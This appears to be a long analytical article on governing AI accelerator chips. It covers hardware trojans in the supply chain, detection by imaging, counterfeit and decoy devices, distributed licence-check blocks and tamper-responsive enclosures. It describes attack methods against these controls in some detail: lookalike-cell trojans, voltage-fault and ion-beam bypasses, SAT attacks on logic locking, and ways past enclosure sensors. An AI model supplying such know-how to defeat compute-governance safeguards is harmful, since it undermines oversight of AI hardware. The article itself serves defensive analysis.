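A chip's designers describe its circuit in a specialised programming language, buy ready-made blocks for common functions from other companies, and use software to turn the result into a layout file. Most of the layout is made of standard cells, small circuits that each perform one simple operation. The factory, or foundry, uses the file to make masks, the stencils used to print each layer of the chip. Different companies, often in different countries, may then test, package and assemble the chips.

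| Stage | What a state could do |
|---|---|
| Design | Add a trojan to the source files, or sell the designers a block that contains one |
| Transfer to the foundry | Alter the layout file on the way or on the foundry's computers |
| Masks and fabrication | Change a mask or a manufacturing step |
| Testing | Approve chips that should fail |
| Key loading | Keep a copy of every device key |
| Packaging and board assembly | Add a hidden component or swap a supporting part |
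| Shipping | Divert chips or exchange them for counterfeits |
| Repair | Open a server on a pretext and replace parts |

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) scores the threat of a trojan according to which insiders collude. The threat scores 10 if everyone colludes, 8 if everyone but the manufacturer does, and 6 if everyone but the designer does. A designer knows which inputs the testers are unlikely to try, while a manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout, where an inspector might see it. The scores rank the cases but do not measure how much worse one is than another.

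Someone who copies identity keys as they are loaded into chips could get the keys to a whole fleet without having to extract them from the chips in a laboratory. Nvidia says it keeps no copies of its chips' identity keys, but outsiders can't confirm this. A chip can avoid the problem by generating its own key and releasing only the public half, but the key's security then depends on the chip's random number generator.

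### What a trojan could do

*A2* (Yang, Hicks et al., 2016) divides a trojan into a trigger, which detects a rare condition, and a payload, which then changes the chip's behaviour. In a governed chip, the payload could make the usage meter skip counts, make the licence check return "yes", or leak the device key through small changes in power use. The trigger keeps the trojan dormant during factory tests, but an owner can easily activate it later by adding a rare sequence of instructions to an otherwise normal workload.

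If the trojan is in the masks, every chip made from them contains it. The attack is then a class break, because the owner can disable the controls on each chip by running a program. Running it breaks no seal, and the chip still passes attestation because its firmware is genuine. But because the chips are identical, dissecting one can expose the trojan in all of them, if the inspector recognises it.

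Almost all public evidence on hardware trojans comes from ones that researchers made themselves. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues wrote in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (2014) that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice. Well-documented cases are still hard to find, either because states rarely use hardware trojans or because the good ones go unnoticed.

### Trojans that researchers have built

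Manufacturers control how silicon conducts by adding traces of other elements, called dopants. A transistor needs two types, each in the right place. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that swapping the types in a few spots can make a circuit always output 1. The wires and the outlines of the transistors stay the same, so ordinary microscope images don't reveal the change.

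The researchers applied the method to a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. By fixing most of its stored bits, they made each 128-bit output depend on only 32 random bits. Encryption inside the generator scrambled the output, so it still passed a standard set of statistical tests. The circuit also passed its built-in self-test. Someone who knew the fixed bits could guess an output by trying about 4 billion possibilities. If a governed chip generated its device key this way, a state might be able to work out the private key from the public key without touching the chip.

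A second trojan changed the power use of two gates in an encryption circuit designed to resist side-channel attacks. For certain inputs, an altered gate used almost 80 percent more energy, though its logical output was always correct. Anyone who knew about the altered gates could recover the secret key from power measurements, but the circuit still resisted many common side-channel attacks.

Dopant changes can only alter existing circuits, which makes it hard to build a sophisticated trigger. Yang and colleagues point out that functional tests are therefore more likely to reveal these changes. Their own trojan, A2, adds a tiny circuit in an empty part of the layout. Each time a chosen wire switches, a little charge flows into a capacitor, which slowly leaks. Normal programs rarely switch that wire, so the capacitor stays nearly empty. A malicious program switches it rapidly until the capacitor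 fills and changes a stored bit, giving the program full control of the processor.

Researchers manufactured a 65-nanometre processor containing the A2 hardware trojan. The attack worked on all ten chips they tested, from −25 to 100 °C, and five ordinary programs never triggered it. The trojan took up less than 0.08 percent of the chip's area. A version with a conventional digital counter would have needed 91 cells. In a governed chip, the same kind of circuit could change the bit that records whether a licence is valid.

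### Comparing chips with their design files

One way to look for a trojan is to photograph the finished circuit and compare it with the layout file. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested this on four chips made at different process nodes (manufacturing generations named after a nominal feature size). According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the researchers could not alter the finished chips, so one group altered the design files instead. A second group then searched for the mismatches without knowing where they were.

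Each chip had ten mismatches with the file. Four were cells where the file showed only filler, and six were cells that differed from the ones in the file. The searchers removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope and used software to compare every cell with the file. Across the four chips, they found 37 of the 40 mismatches, including all 16 cells that the file showed as filler. This suggests that A2, which also fills an empty space, would be easier to find by imaging than by testing.

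The three changes they missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the images to find out whether the microscope had caused the misses. Their software found every replaced cell by comparing the positions of vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots, instead of whole pictures.

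| Process node | Cells on the chip | Replaced cells found, 2023 | False alarms, 2023 | Replaced cells found, 2026 | False alarms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The false alarms in the table are for replaced cells. Someone has to examine each one, which is a minor nuisance with 91 alarms but a serious burden with 5,000. The number was large at 65 nanometres because the software mistook bright flaws in the images for vias.

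The perfect score is only partly reassuring, because the 2023 team chose its replacements at random, and Dorschel and colleagues found that a careful attacker could choose better ones. They identified five pairs of standard cells in the 28-nanometre chip that do different things but have identical via patterns. The 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one such pair each, and the 65-nanometre chip had none. Most of the pairs are logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that inverts it.

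To show what this allows, the researchers designed trojans for a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, and no wires had to move. The researchers did not manufacture these chips. The trojans had no trigger, so they were always active, and a test that attempted a forbidden operation would have exposed them.

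Current AI accelerators use nodes of about 5 nanometres or less. It is hard to find public studies that compare whole chips at those nodes with their design files. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look even more alike as features shrink, a problem that sharper images alone would not fix. Their prediction rests on a single set of 28-nanometre cells, but it would be unwise to assume that detection improves at smaller nodes.

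Large chips also take longer to photograph. The 28-nanometre chip, with an area of just under one square millimetre, took about 36 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need more than three years to photograph an 800-square-millimetre accelerator. Smaller features require finer images, and halving the width of a pixel quadruples the number of pixels. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum note that some microscopes are designed specifically for chips, and that a clean room would keep off dust, which can hide a whole row of cells.

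A small security circuit would take much less time to photograph. At the same rate, a block the size of the Adams Bridge signing circuit would take about four hours, or less than three days with pixels a quarter as wide. But an inspector who photographed only that block would miss a change to the wires that carry its output to the rest of the chip. This favours flexHEG's separate guarantee processor, which inspectors could photograph in full. Making that processor with an older 40-nanometre process would make trojans easier to see, but would also make the processor easier for the owner's laboratory to probe.

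Designers can exclude the lookalike cells with very little increase in chip area. When Dorschel and colleagues barred the nine cell types in the five identical pairs from a 28-nanometre design, its area grew by 0.013 percent. A malicious foundry could still insert those cells, but they would no longer resemble any cell in the intended design.

Dopant trojans remain hard to detect. Special electron-microscope techniques can make dopants visible, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that using them evenly across a whole die would be expensive and difficult. Comparing a chip electrically with a trusted one doesn't destroy it, but according to Becker and colleagues, this method typically misses trojans more than 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the circuit around them. On a chip with 80 billion transistors, a trojan could contain millions of transistors and still fall below that limit. The method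 also requires a chip that everyone already trusts.

### Counterfeits, clones and decoys

Counterfeit chips are much better documented than trojans. Becker and colleagues recount that in 2010 prosecutors charged a chip broker called VisionTech with selling fakes, many destined for train brakes, fighter-jet radar and missile control systems. Some counterfeiters relabel cheaper chips, and others salvage old chips from discarded equipment.

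The owner of a governed chip could use the same tricks to mislead an inspector. It could report that a chip had failed, hand over a worn-out one with a forged serial number, and use the original for unreported work. In *Part III* of their flexHEG series, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. A dead chip can't prove its identity with a cryptographic signature, so the facility would also need a physical way to recognise it.

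A clone could be an ordinary computer with a stolen device key inside a convincing case. The owner could show it to inspectors while the real accelerator worked elsewhere. A decoy might not need the key, because it could forward the inspector's challenge to the real chip over a hidden connection and return the answer. TEE.fail similarly used reports from a GPU in another machine.

An inspector can block the forwarding trick by disconnecting the device and testing it in a shielded box, but this wouldn't expose a decoy with a stolen key. A better test would be to have the device complete a large calculation at full speed, because a decoy without a working accelerator would be too slow. To pass, the owner would have to leave a real accelerator of similar power in the rack, which defeats much of the purpose of the decoy.

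Swapping a supporting part requires less skill than any of this. If a network card enforces the limit on how many chips can work together, the owner can install a card that ignores the limit. The owner can also prolong a licence by fitting a slower clock to the circuit board. Repairs give the owner an innocent reason to open the server. The remedy is to put as many of these functions as possible on the governed chip, and to have the chip require a signed response from any outside part it must rely on. For the clock, the licence provider could also send signed time messages.

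### What registries, unique keys and PUFs add

Aarne and Petrie propose a registry of chips and their owners, ideally with locations, backed by random inspections. Inspectors could then notice a missing chip or two devices with the same identity. The registry would also cover data centres, chip factories and some manufacturing equipment, because inspectors could not use a list of chips alone to detect chips that were never registered.

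A unique key lets the inspector match a device to its registry entry, but the match proves only that the device has access to the key. Deriving the key from a physical unclonable function (PUF) stops a counterfeiter from simply burning the same key into another chip's fuses. It doesn't help once an attacker has read the key while the chip was using it, because a computer can then sign with the key without the PUF. Someone honest must also supervise the original PUF measurement, or a counterfeit may be registered from the start.

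None of these measures detects a trojan, because a chip with a malicious circuit still has a real serial number, a valid key, a working PUF and a location that matches the registry.

### Joint oversight of production

Aarne and Petrie therefore want rival states to watch each other make the chips. Every factory would have representatives of each bloc, cameras and strict access controls. Manufacturing equipment might even be locked so that it can't produce a different design without an international body's approval. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, and chips would travel between sites in tamper-evident packaging.

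Under this plan, each production line would send its chips to randomly chosen test sites, so an attacker couldn't rely on one corrupt site to approve a bad batch. Buyers would also receive a random mixture of devices, so a state that had sabotaged a batch couldn't count on buying it. About one in 1,000 finished devices would undergo much more thorough testing, including detailed imaging for at least some of those devices.

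The overseers would publish their procedures and pay rewards to people who found weaknesses. They would also give researchers randomly selected devices to attack, and invite intelligence agencies to try to corrupt the production process. Chip designers have already held smaller contests. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025), four teams of 23 designers in total tried to secure chip layouts before manufacture, while three experts kept trying to insert trojans.

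Overseeing the factory doesn't help if the trojan is already in the approved design. Publishing the design lets every state search it, but a deliberate weakness can look like an ordinary engineering choice. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards in this way. They suggest that rival states develop the most sensitive parts together and justify each choice to one another. They suggest this especially for the enclosure, because engineers can't verify physical defences as rigorously as logic.

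States that can't cooperate so closely could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would work only if both gave the same output. A trojan in only one processor then couldn't approve forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the cost of security from, say, 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent. Both sides would still need a way to trust the part that compares the outputs, such as placing it inside two enclosures, one from each bloc. And if a mismatch locks the device, either bloc could hide a trojan that causes a mismatch on command to shut down the other's chips.

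### Would production be the weakest link?

Aarne and Petrie argue that even imperfect versions of these safeguards would probably make production harder to attack than some other part of the system. An attacker would have to sabotage factory equipment without the overseers noticing, corrupt the random assignment, and hope that nobody chose an altered chip for imaging or recognised the change.

That argument works best against an attacker who sabotages only some of the chips. If the trojan is in the design or the masks, it is in every chip, and random assignment no longer matters because every buyer receives it, including the state that planted it. Testing more samples also helps less, since a method that can't detect the trojan in one chip will miss it in the next. The 63 percent that Aarne and Petrie give as the chance of catching 1,000 bad chips is only the chance that at least one enters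 the sample. Most of the protection against a dormant trojan made from lookalike cells or dopant changes would have to come from securing the design files and masks and choosing cells that inspectors can tell apart.

The host state also has advantages that inspectors cannot remove. It has legal power over the factory and its staff, and its own agencies would hold many of the records needed for background checks. If it can recruit people in design, manufacturing and testing, the safeguards at those stages no longer fail independently. Inspectors from a rival bloc make this harder, but they would have to understand a very complicated process well enough to notice a small deviation.

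Even so, the claim is plausible as a comparison with today's alternatives. Corrupting production in a factory with many foreign inspectors would be far harder than repeating Roche's attack on certified security chips or the voltage faults that defeated AMD's security processor. But this is partly because the other defenses are weak, and the gap would narrow if enclosures and boot code improved. A successful production attack would also free every affected chip from its controls without further laboratory work, so a state might spend much more on it than on stealing one key.

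### States that make their own chips

For a state with its own advanced factories, making accelerators without the governance function is simpler than planting a trojan. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that nothing in their design would physically prevent this. They rely instead on agreed thresholds for which chips need the function, factory inspections, and intelligence agencies looking for secret production.

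A state that admits inspectors could still try to make more governed chips than it registers, or divert some before the controls are installed. Inspectors would find this hard to rule out by counting chips, because some of the chips on every wafer (the silicon disc on which a factory prints them) are defective. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers with 60 large chips on each. If 65 percent of the chips work but the factory reports 60 percent, it can hide 30,000 working chips among the rejects. Inspectors would have to test the rejects or watch their destruction. They could also count the memory stacks and packaging materials that every finished accelerator needs.

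Guarding against hidden circuits and counterfeit parts becomes harder as more countries learn to make advanced chips. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip governance would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. He thinks production could spread beyond today's few manufacturers over a similar period, so inspectors may need access to factories that have not been built yet.

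## Can the check be built in so that removing it breaks the chip?

Even if a chip has sound firmware and no hidden circuits, an owner with a focused ion beam can bypass a single licence check by altering the wire that carries its result. The rest of the chip still works because it doesn't depend on the check.

The designs that manufacturers could deploy soonest have this weakness. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licence check that a manufacturer could add to existing chips with a firmware update, possibly within a year. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a stronger alternative that spreads thousands of separate checks across the chip, each controlling something the chip needs to work.

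### How the blocks work

Each check is a small circuit called a security block, which repeats the same cycle:

1. When the chip powers up, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the function it controls doesn't work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it to the authoriser, usually through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into the silicon. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance by a set amount.
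5. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the function stops again.

The authoriser never has to send a "stop" signal, which an owner could block by shielding or disconnecting the chip. An ordinary processor on the chip can collect the random numbers and hand out the licences. It doesn't have to be secure, because it can't forge a signature.

The controlled function could be an adder, or a switch that sends data left or right depending on the data's address. The switch seems the better choice because neural networks tolerate small arithmetic errors. A chip with a few bad adders might still be useful, but a chip that sends data to the wrong place would not be. The design puts the block's most important transistors right beside those of the function it controls, so that a careless edit destroys both.

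### How much space the blocks need

A compact circuit for checking ECDSA signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The paper rounds this up to 40,000 per block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors looks tight once designers add fault detectors, masking and cryptography that takes the same time for every input. His concern is justified, because the rounded-up figure leaves only 4,000 transistors for everything except the signature check, and storing the 128-bit number takes about 2,500 of them, at roughly 20 per bit. But this is mainly an objection to the transistor estimate. Blocks four times as large would still use only 2 percent of the H100's transistors, and the main design doesn't need masking because it holds no secret.

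Signatures that resist quantum computers are a bigger problem. The paper recommends them for some blocks, but the Adams Bridge circuit for ML-DSA, one such signature scheme, covers 0.114 square millimetres, so 10,000 copies would be larger than a whole accelerator die. A block only has to check signatures, which takes less circuitry than making them, but the circuit would still have to shrink about 140-fold for 10,000 copies to fit in 1 percent of the die.

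### The attacks the paper considers

The paper mainly considers attacks by a secret, non-state project that has a billion dollars and aims to unlock at least 10,000 chips. It treats a state that attacks openly as a more ambitious case.

| Attack | The paper's answer |
|---|---|
| Reuse an old licence | Tie each licence to a fresh random number |
| Write programs that avoid the blocks | Audit the layout so that several blocks guard every path |
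| Disturb the check with a voltage change or laser | Use many blocks, vary their timing, and reset the allowance if a detector notices a fault |
| Rewire the blocks with an ion beam | Make thousands of edits necessary, put security transistors beside essential ones, and duplicate the counters |
| Extract secrets | Store only a public key |
| Sabotage the design or manufacture | Audit the design and take apart a sample of chips |
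| Break the signature scheme | Mix several schemes and include some blocks without cryptography |
| Steal the authoriser's private key | Require several parties to sign, and use different keys for different batches |
| Destroy the private key so that nobody can issue licences | Keep encrypted backups in several places |
| Cut communications | Make licences last for days, and deliver them by satellite or by hand if necessary |

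The design is strongest against rewiring. If each edit took ten minutes, 10,000 edits would take 69 days of continuous work on one chip. If each edit had a 99.9 percent chance of leaving the chip working, only about one chip in 22,000 would survive all 10,000. At 99.99 percent, though, 37 percent would survive, so the protection depends heavily on how likely each edit is to break the chip.

The paper also argues that chips below 7 nanometres have features too small for common ion beams, which use gallium. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because even on a 5-nanometre chip the closest wires are roughly 30 nanometres apart, centre to centre, and helium ion beams are finer than gallium ones.

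An owner may not have to defeat every block. Manufacturers already sell accelerators with some faulty cores switched off, and an owner could similarly defeat the blocks on some cores and leave the rest unused. The owner would still have to defeat the blocks that guard shared parts, such as the memory controllers.

Redundancy helps much less against voltage faults, because one voltage drop can reach every block at once. The blocks also don't have to fail at the same time, since a block that wrongly accepts a licence keeps its allowance while the attacker works on the others. If each attempt reached all 10,000 blocks, with the success rate and speed that Buhren and Krachenfels achieved on AMD's Zen 3 processor, defeating them all would take about seven hours, compared with 40 minutes for one. This assumes that failed attempts neither restart the chip nor reset any allowances. The detectors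 that reset the allowance may therefore matter more than the number of blocks, even though they barely fit in the transistor budget.

If someone stole the authoriser's private key, it would be hard to recover from the theft. The public key is part of the silicon, so chips already in use would accept the thief's licences for as long as the chips worked. Giving each batch its own key would limit the damage, but the manufacturer would have to change at least one mask for every batch.

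### One flaw in every block

Redundancy protects against cutting, because each cut affects only one block, but not against a logic error that all the blocks share. Until 2022, for example, some versions of Java accepted an ECDSA signature of all zeros as valid for any message. If the blocks had the same error, an owner could get past the check in all 10,000 of them by sending zeros. This would work on every chip of that model, and no firmware update could fix it.

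Factory test circuits could also connect blocks that are supposed to be independent. They usually link a chip's registers so that testers can load values into them and read the results. An attacker who reactivated these circuits might be able to write a large allowance into every block. Designers could leave the blocks out of the test circuits, but the factory would then need another way to check them for defects.

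The paper suggests producing several physical layouts from the same source design. An attacker would then have to work out a different edit for each layout, but a logic error in the source would still appear in all of them. Using several different block designs is a better remedy because, if each design controls something essential, a flaw in one doesn't unlock the whole chip.

The alternatives also have weaknesses. One type replaces the random number with a counter stored in fuses, which takes about 2,000 bits for five years of daily licences. Burning a fuse requires a high voltage from outside the block, so an owner who cuts that supply may be able to stop the counter and reuse a licence. Another type shares a secret key with the authoriser, so it needs the masking that the main design avoids.

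A third type uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence must supply the 50 that the block requests. After about 100 licences, an owner would know at most half the bits. A typical request would then include 25 unknown bits, and the paper estimates that guessing them would take about a year at one guess a second. But some requests contain far fewer unknown bits, so if the block makes a new request after each wrong guess, an owner would succeed about once in 1.8 million tries. At two seconds per try, that would take six weeks.

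More blocks also mean more ways for an honest owner's chip to fail. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking during the chip's life, about 1 percent of chips with 10,000 blocks would lose an essential function.

### Hiding or locking the circuit

Designers could also try to stop an attacker from understanding the blocks. Camouflage uses gates that look alike under a microscope but do different things. Logic locking adds inputs for a secret key, and the circuit gives wrong results without it. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (Aksoy, Munir and Akleylek, 2026) explains that locking can stop a foundry from selling extra copies of a chip, because the designer loads the key after manufacture.

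Both methods have a poor record. The best-known attack uses a SAT solver, a program that finds values that make a logical formula true. The solver looks for an input on which two possible keys would give different outputs. The attacker tries that input on a working chip, rules out every key that would have given a different output from the chip's, and repeats. If each test ruled out half the remaining keys, 128 tests would find a 128-bit key. *Designing with Deception* (2025) notes that the attack also works on camouflage if the attacker treats each gate's unknown function as part of the key. *SAT-based Reverse Engineering of Gate-Level Schematics using Fault Injection and Probing* (2018) showed, for small circuits, that fault injection and probing make the attack stronger.

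Designers responded with circuits in which each test rules out only one wrong key. But a wrong key then causes errors on very few inputs, so an AI developer might run the chip with one without noticing. These circuits also contain recognisable structures, which attackers can use to recover the key without testing a working chip, according to *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026). *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) therefore warns against assuming that "SAT-resistant" means secure.

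Adding a strong cipher didn't fix this. One scheme passed the key through AES and used the output to lock the circuit. Aksoy and colleagues defeated it without breaking AES. On an unlocked chip, the cipher's output never changes, because its only input is the fixed key, so they could replace the cipher with constants. They found where the cipher joined the rest of the circuit, removed the cipher, and used a SAT solver to find the values it had supplied.

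Some newer attacks don't need a working chip. *Revisiting Logic Encryption* (Karn, Mankali and colleagues, 2025) describes one called MuxLink, which uses machine learning to predict hidden connections, with up to 100 percent accuracy on some leading schemes. The paper proposes encrypting the circuit's design instead, but tests this only against attackers without a working chip, and the owner of a governed chip has one.

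Logic locking is a poor substitute for a licence. The correct key depends on the circuit, so without further protection every chip made from the same masks needs the same key, and an attacker who extracts it once can unlock them all. Camouflaging the circuit with lookalike cells could delay the first attacker, but it would also hinder inspectors, since those cells can hide trojans.

### Blocks, enclosures and existing counters

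The main alternatives to distributed blocks are a guarantee processor inside an enclosure and the performance counters that accelerators already have. The table compares what an attacker must do in each case. The first two time estimates come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and the third is Petrie's 2024 estimate for a firmware licence.

| Design | What the attacker must defeat | How often | Time to deploy |
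|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed blocks | The blocks guarding every function the owner needs, or a flaw they share | Up to 10,000 edits per chip, or one flaw for all chips | 2–5 years, in new chips |
| Enclosed guarantee processor | The enclosure, then the processor or its connections | Once per enclosure, or one firmware flaw for all | 1–3 years, added to existing hardware |
| Existing counters | Secure boot, or the software that reports the counts | Once per chip, or one firmware flaw for all | About 1 year |

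Petrie and Aarne are less optimistic about new chips, estimating that accelerators with built-in protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Their estimate of one to three years for an enclosure covers only a tamper-evident one, which wouldn't stop an owner who doesn't mind being caught.

The accelerator doesn't depend on a guarantee processor added to existing hardware in the way it depends on the blocks. If the processor sits in the network card, for example, an owner who gets inside the enclosure can swap in an ordinary card. Putting the processor on the accelerator's die would make its connections harder to alter, but that again requires a new chip. Ansari sees an advantage in having a single boundary to defend, since each distributed block is exposed on the chip. He also notes that nobody has published how much performance a chip loses when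 all its data passes through a guarantee processor.

The two approaches can work together. Petrie's off-switch paper lists an enclosure among its defences, which an attacker would have to get through before editing any blocks. Authorised parties can also repair a guarantee processor's firmware, whereas a flaw in the blocks may last as long as the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that insecure AI chips may have to be replaced.

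Reusing existing counters is the quickest option and the easiest to defeat. NVIDIA offers a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, that uses a program on the owner's server to send usage and health data to the company. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the program also sends signed measurements that show whether the GPU's firmware and configuration are genuine. NVIDIA doesn't say that the usage figures are signed, and the owner controls the server that sends them. Ansari would use existing counters for domestic rules where data-centre operators cooperate, and enclosed processors for international agreements.

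Distributed blocks also need the chip designer's consent. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware* says the company's GPUs should not have kill switches, which it calls a gift to hackers and hostile actors, and objects especially to "single-point controls". Spreading blocks across the silicon doesn't fully meet that objection, because whoever holds the licensing key could still shut down every chip by refusing to sign. If several parties all had to sign, any one of them could cause a shutdown.

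## Can an enclosure detect entry and disable the chip in time?

Distributed blocks and guarantee processors are both safer inside an enclosure that reacts when someone breaks in. Chipmakers also recommend enclosures against attacks their chips can't resist. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port*, a bulletin about an attack through the back of its FPGAs, advises customers at high risk to consider tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures.

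Companies have sold tamper-responsive enclosures for decades, mainly to protect keys in small devices that run fairly cool. An enclosure for a governed AI chip has to let out more than a kilowatt of heat, and it may have to permanently disable the chip if it detects entry.

### Modules built for banks

The best-known devices with tamper-detecting enclosures are IBM's cryptographic coprocessors, plug-in cards that banks use to store keys and check PINs. If someone opens the casing, the card erases its keys. The main standard for such devices is the US government's FIPS 140, which has four levels. According to *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021), devices at the third level and above must detect physical attacks and erase their secrets.

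One Amazon module certified at Level 3 has a hard metal case, a removable cover and a switch that triggers erasure. An attacker who drills through the side of the case might never disturb the switch. Level 4 requires protection on every side and against abnormal voltages and temperatures. IBM's 4767, certified at Level 4, has a mesh around the circuit board plus voltage and temperature sensors. Temperature matters because very cold memory can keep its contents for a while after losing power.

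A Level 4 certificate, like the certificates of the chips that Roche broke, is limited evidence that a device would withstand a state. The standard also requires a device to erase its secrets, but erasing them need not reduce its computing power. Petrie and Aarne counted only four Level 4 devices in April 2025, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, but neither company publishes much about how its defences work.

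In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted keys from the IBM 4758 without touching its casing. Anderson had judged the module's physical protection to be good. They used permissions that a single bank employee might hold to send the module a series of legitimate commands, which made it release keys protected only by a weaker key. They found that weaker key in about two days with a $1,000 circuit board. IBM later corrected the software. A guarantee processor would be exposed to similar attacks, because it has to accept licences, updates and data from outside, and the enclosure's sensors do not detect attacks that exploit badly designed commands.

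### Conductive meshes

The traditional enclosure is a sheet of fine conducting lines wrapped around the circuit board. A sensor inside passes a small current through the lines. If a drill cuts a line, the sensor detects the break and the device erases its keys. The keys are stored in memory that needs constant power, so a battery has to supply both the memory and the sensor whenever the device is unplugged.

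Cutting through a line in the enclosure is easy to detect, but careful partial damage is harder to notice. If an attacker scrapes away half the width of a 10-metre copper line over a length of 0.3 millimetres, the line's resistance rises by about 0.003 percent. Warming the line by one degree raises it by about 0.4 percent, more than 100 times as much. Designers can compensate for temperature by comparing neighbouring lines, which warm up together. They can also measure capacitance, the ability of two nearby lines to store charge. This changes when a metal tool comes close or part of a line is removed, even if no line breaks. An attacker can still try to bridge a line before cutting it, as Tarnovsky did with the mesh on Infineon's chip.

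Sensitive measurements need power, which a battery can't supply for long. A 1,000 milliamp-hour battery that has to last a year in storage can deliver only about 0.1 milliamps. Obermaier and Immler (2018) surveyed battery-backed designs in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* and concluded that this limit conflicts with the need for a sensitive sensor. They valued the designs' instant response but noted that the battery adds weight, makes the system less robust, rules out long storage and complicates shipping. An abstract published by CCC (2019), a German hackers' association, for a talk on commercial modules mentions carbon meshes, light detectors and temperature sensors. It adds that researchers had recently questioned the security of such products and that manufacturers had discontinued some of them.

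### Enclosures that produce a key

Obermaier and Immler preferred enclosures that act as a physical unclonable function (PUF). A circuit inside such an enclosure measures small random differences in the cover's electrical properties each time it starts up and turns them into a key. If someone drills through the cover while the power is off, the measurements change and the key is lost. Immler and colleagues (2018) built a cover of this kind that needs no battery, described in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*.

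The key must stay the same as the temperature changes, so the circuit has to correct small measurement errors. An attacker whose damage changes the measurements by less than the circuit can correct still gets the key. Designers therefore have to set the tolerance above normal drift but below the change caused by the smallest hole they want to detect.

Petrie and Aarne also warn that producing the key may take seconds, which is fine at start-up but may be too slow to detect a break-in while the chip runs. They therefore suggest pairing the PUF with an active sensor. To stop an attacker from reading the key while the chip is using it, designers could arrange the enclosure so that nobody can reach the relevant wires without first destroying the PUF.

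Even a perfect PUF cover mainly protects secrets. An owner who tears it off loses the key but keeps an undamaged accelerator, and one leaked copy of the firmware could be enough to run it.

### Radio waves

Radio waves bounce around a closed metal case in a pattern that depends on everything inside. Staat and colleagues placed two antennas in a case, measured how signals travelled between them at 500 frequencies from 2 to 9 gigahertz, and compared later readings with the first. To simulate an attack, a robot pushed medical needles through holes in the lid.

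In an empty aluminium box, the system detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres deep. Detection was harder in a running Dell server, because fans and temperature changes also altered the signal. The researchers ran the server for a short training period and discarded the 30 percent of frequencies that varied most. They report that the system then reliably detected a needle 1 millimetre thick, at a depth of 40 millimetres, for ten days. When they pooled results from all needle positions, however, readings with and without the needle sometimes overlapped slightly.

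The method has blind regions. Fields are weak close to a metal wall, and even in the empty box a needle had no noticeable effect in the first 10 millimetres of insertion. The underside of the server's main board would probably be poorly covered for the same reason. Other parts of the case were in radio shadow, so the ten-day test used only 117 of the 170 positions that a needle could reach. More antennas would improve coverage.

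The 2.5-millimetre holes in the lid barely affected the shielding, so an attacker might be able to drill through the wall and no further, then shine an infrared laser through the hole without changing the radio signal. The published tests used only metal needles, so they don't show whether this would work.

Radio sensing is attractive because it is cheap and can be reset. Staat and colleagues got satisfactory results, with some loss of accuracy, from transceivers that cost less than $5. A technician can also open the case, make a repair and record a new reference, whereas a mesh can't be opened and resealed. An inspector would have to supervise the recording, because the owner could otherwise install a probe first and include it in the new reference.

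In the follow-up study *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) list three remaining problems: attackers may manipulate the signals, noise makes readings unreliable, and regulators restrict the use of such a wide band. They found that adding a panel that electronically changes how it reflects radio waves improved security, sensitivity and robustness.

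### Stopping a thief and stopping an owner

| Response to an alarm | Against someone stealing a key | Against an owner who wants the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the keys | Works if it finishes in time | Does little unless the chip needs a key to run |
| Blow a few fuses | Does little unless the fuses held the key | An ion beam may be able to reconnect them |
| Set antifuses across the chip | May leave the key readable | Strong, but needs a new chip design |
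| Send a destructive voltage pulse | May leave the key readable | Strong if it destroys essential circuits |
| Ignite a reactive film | Works if the heat reaches the key | Strong, but experimental |

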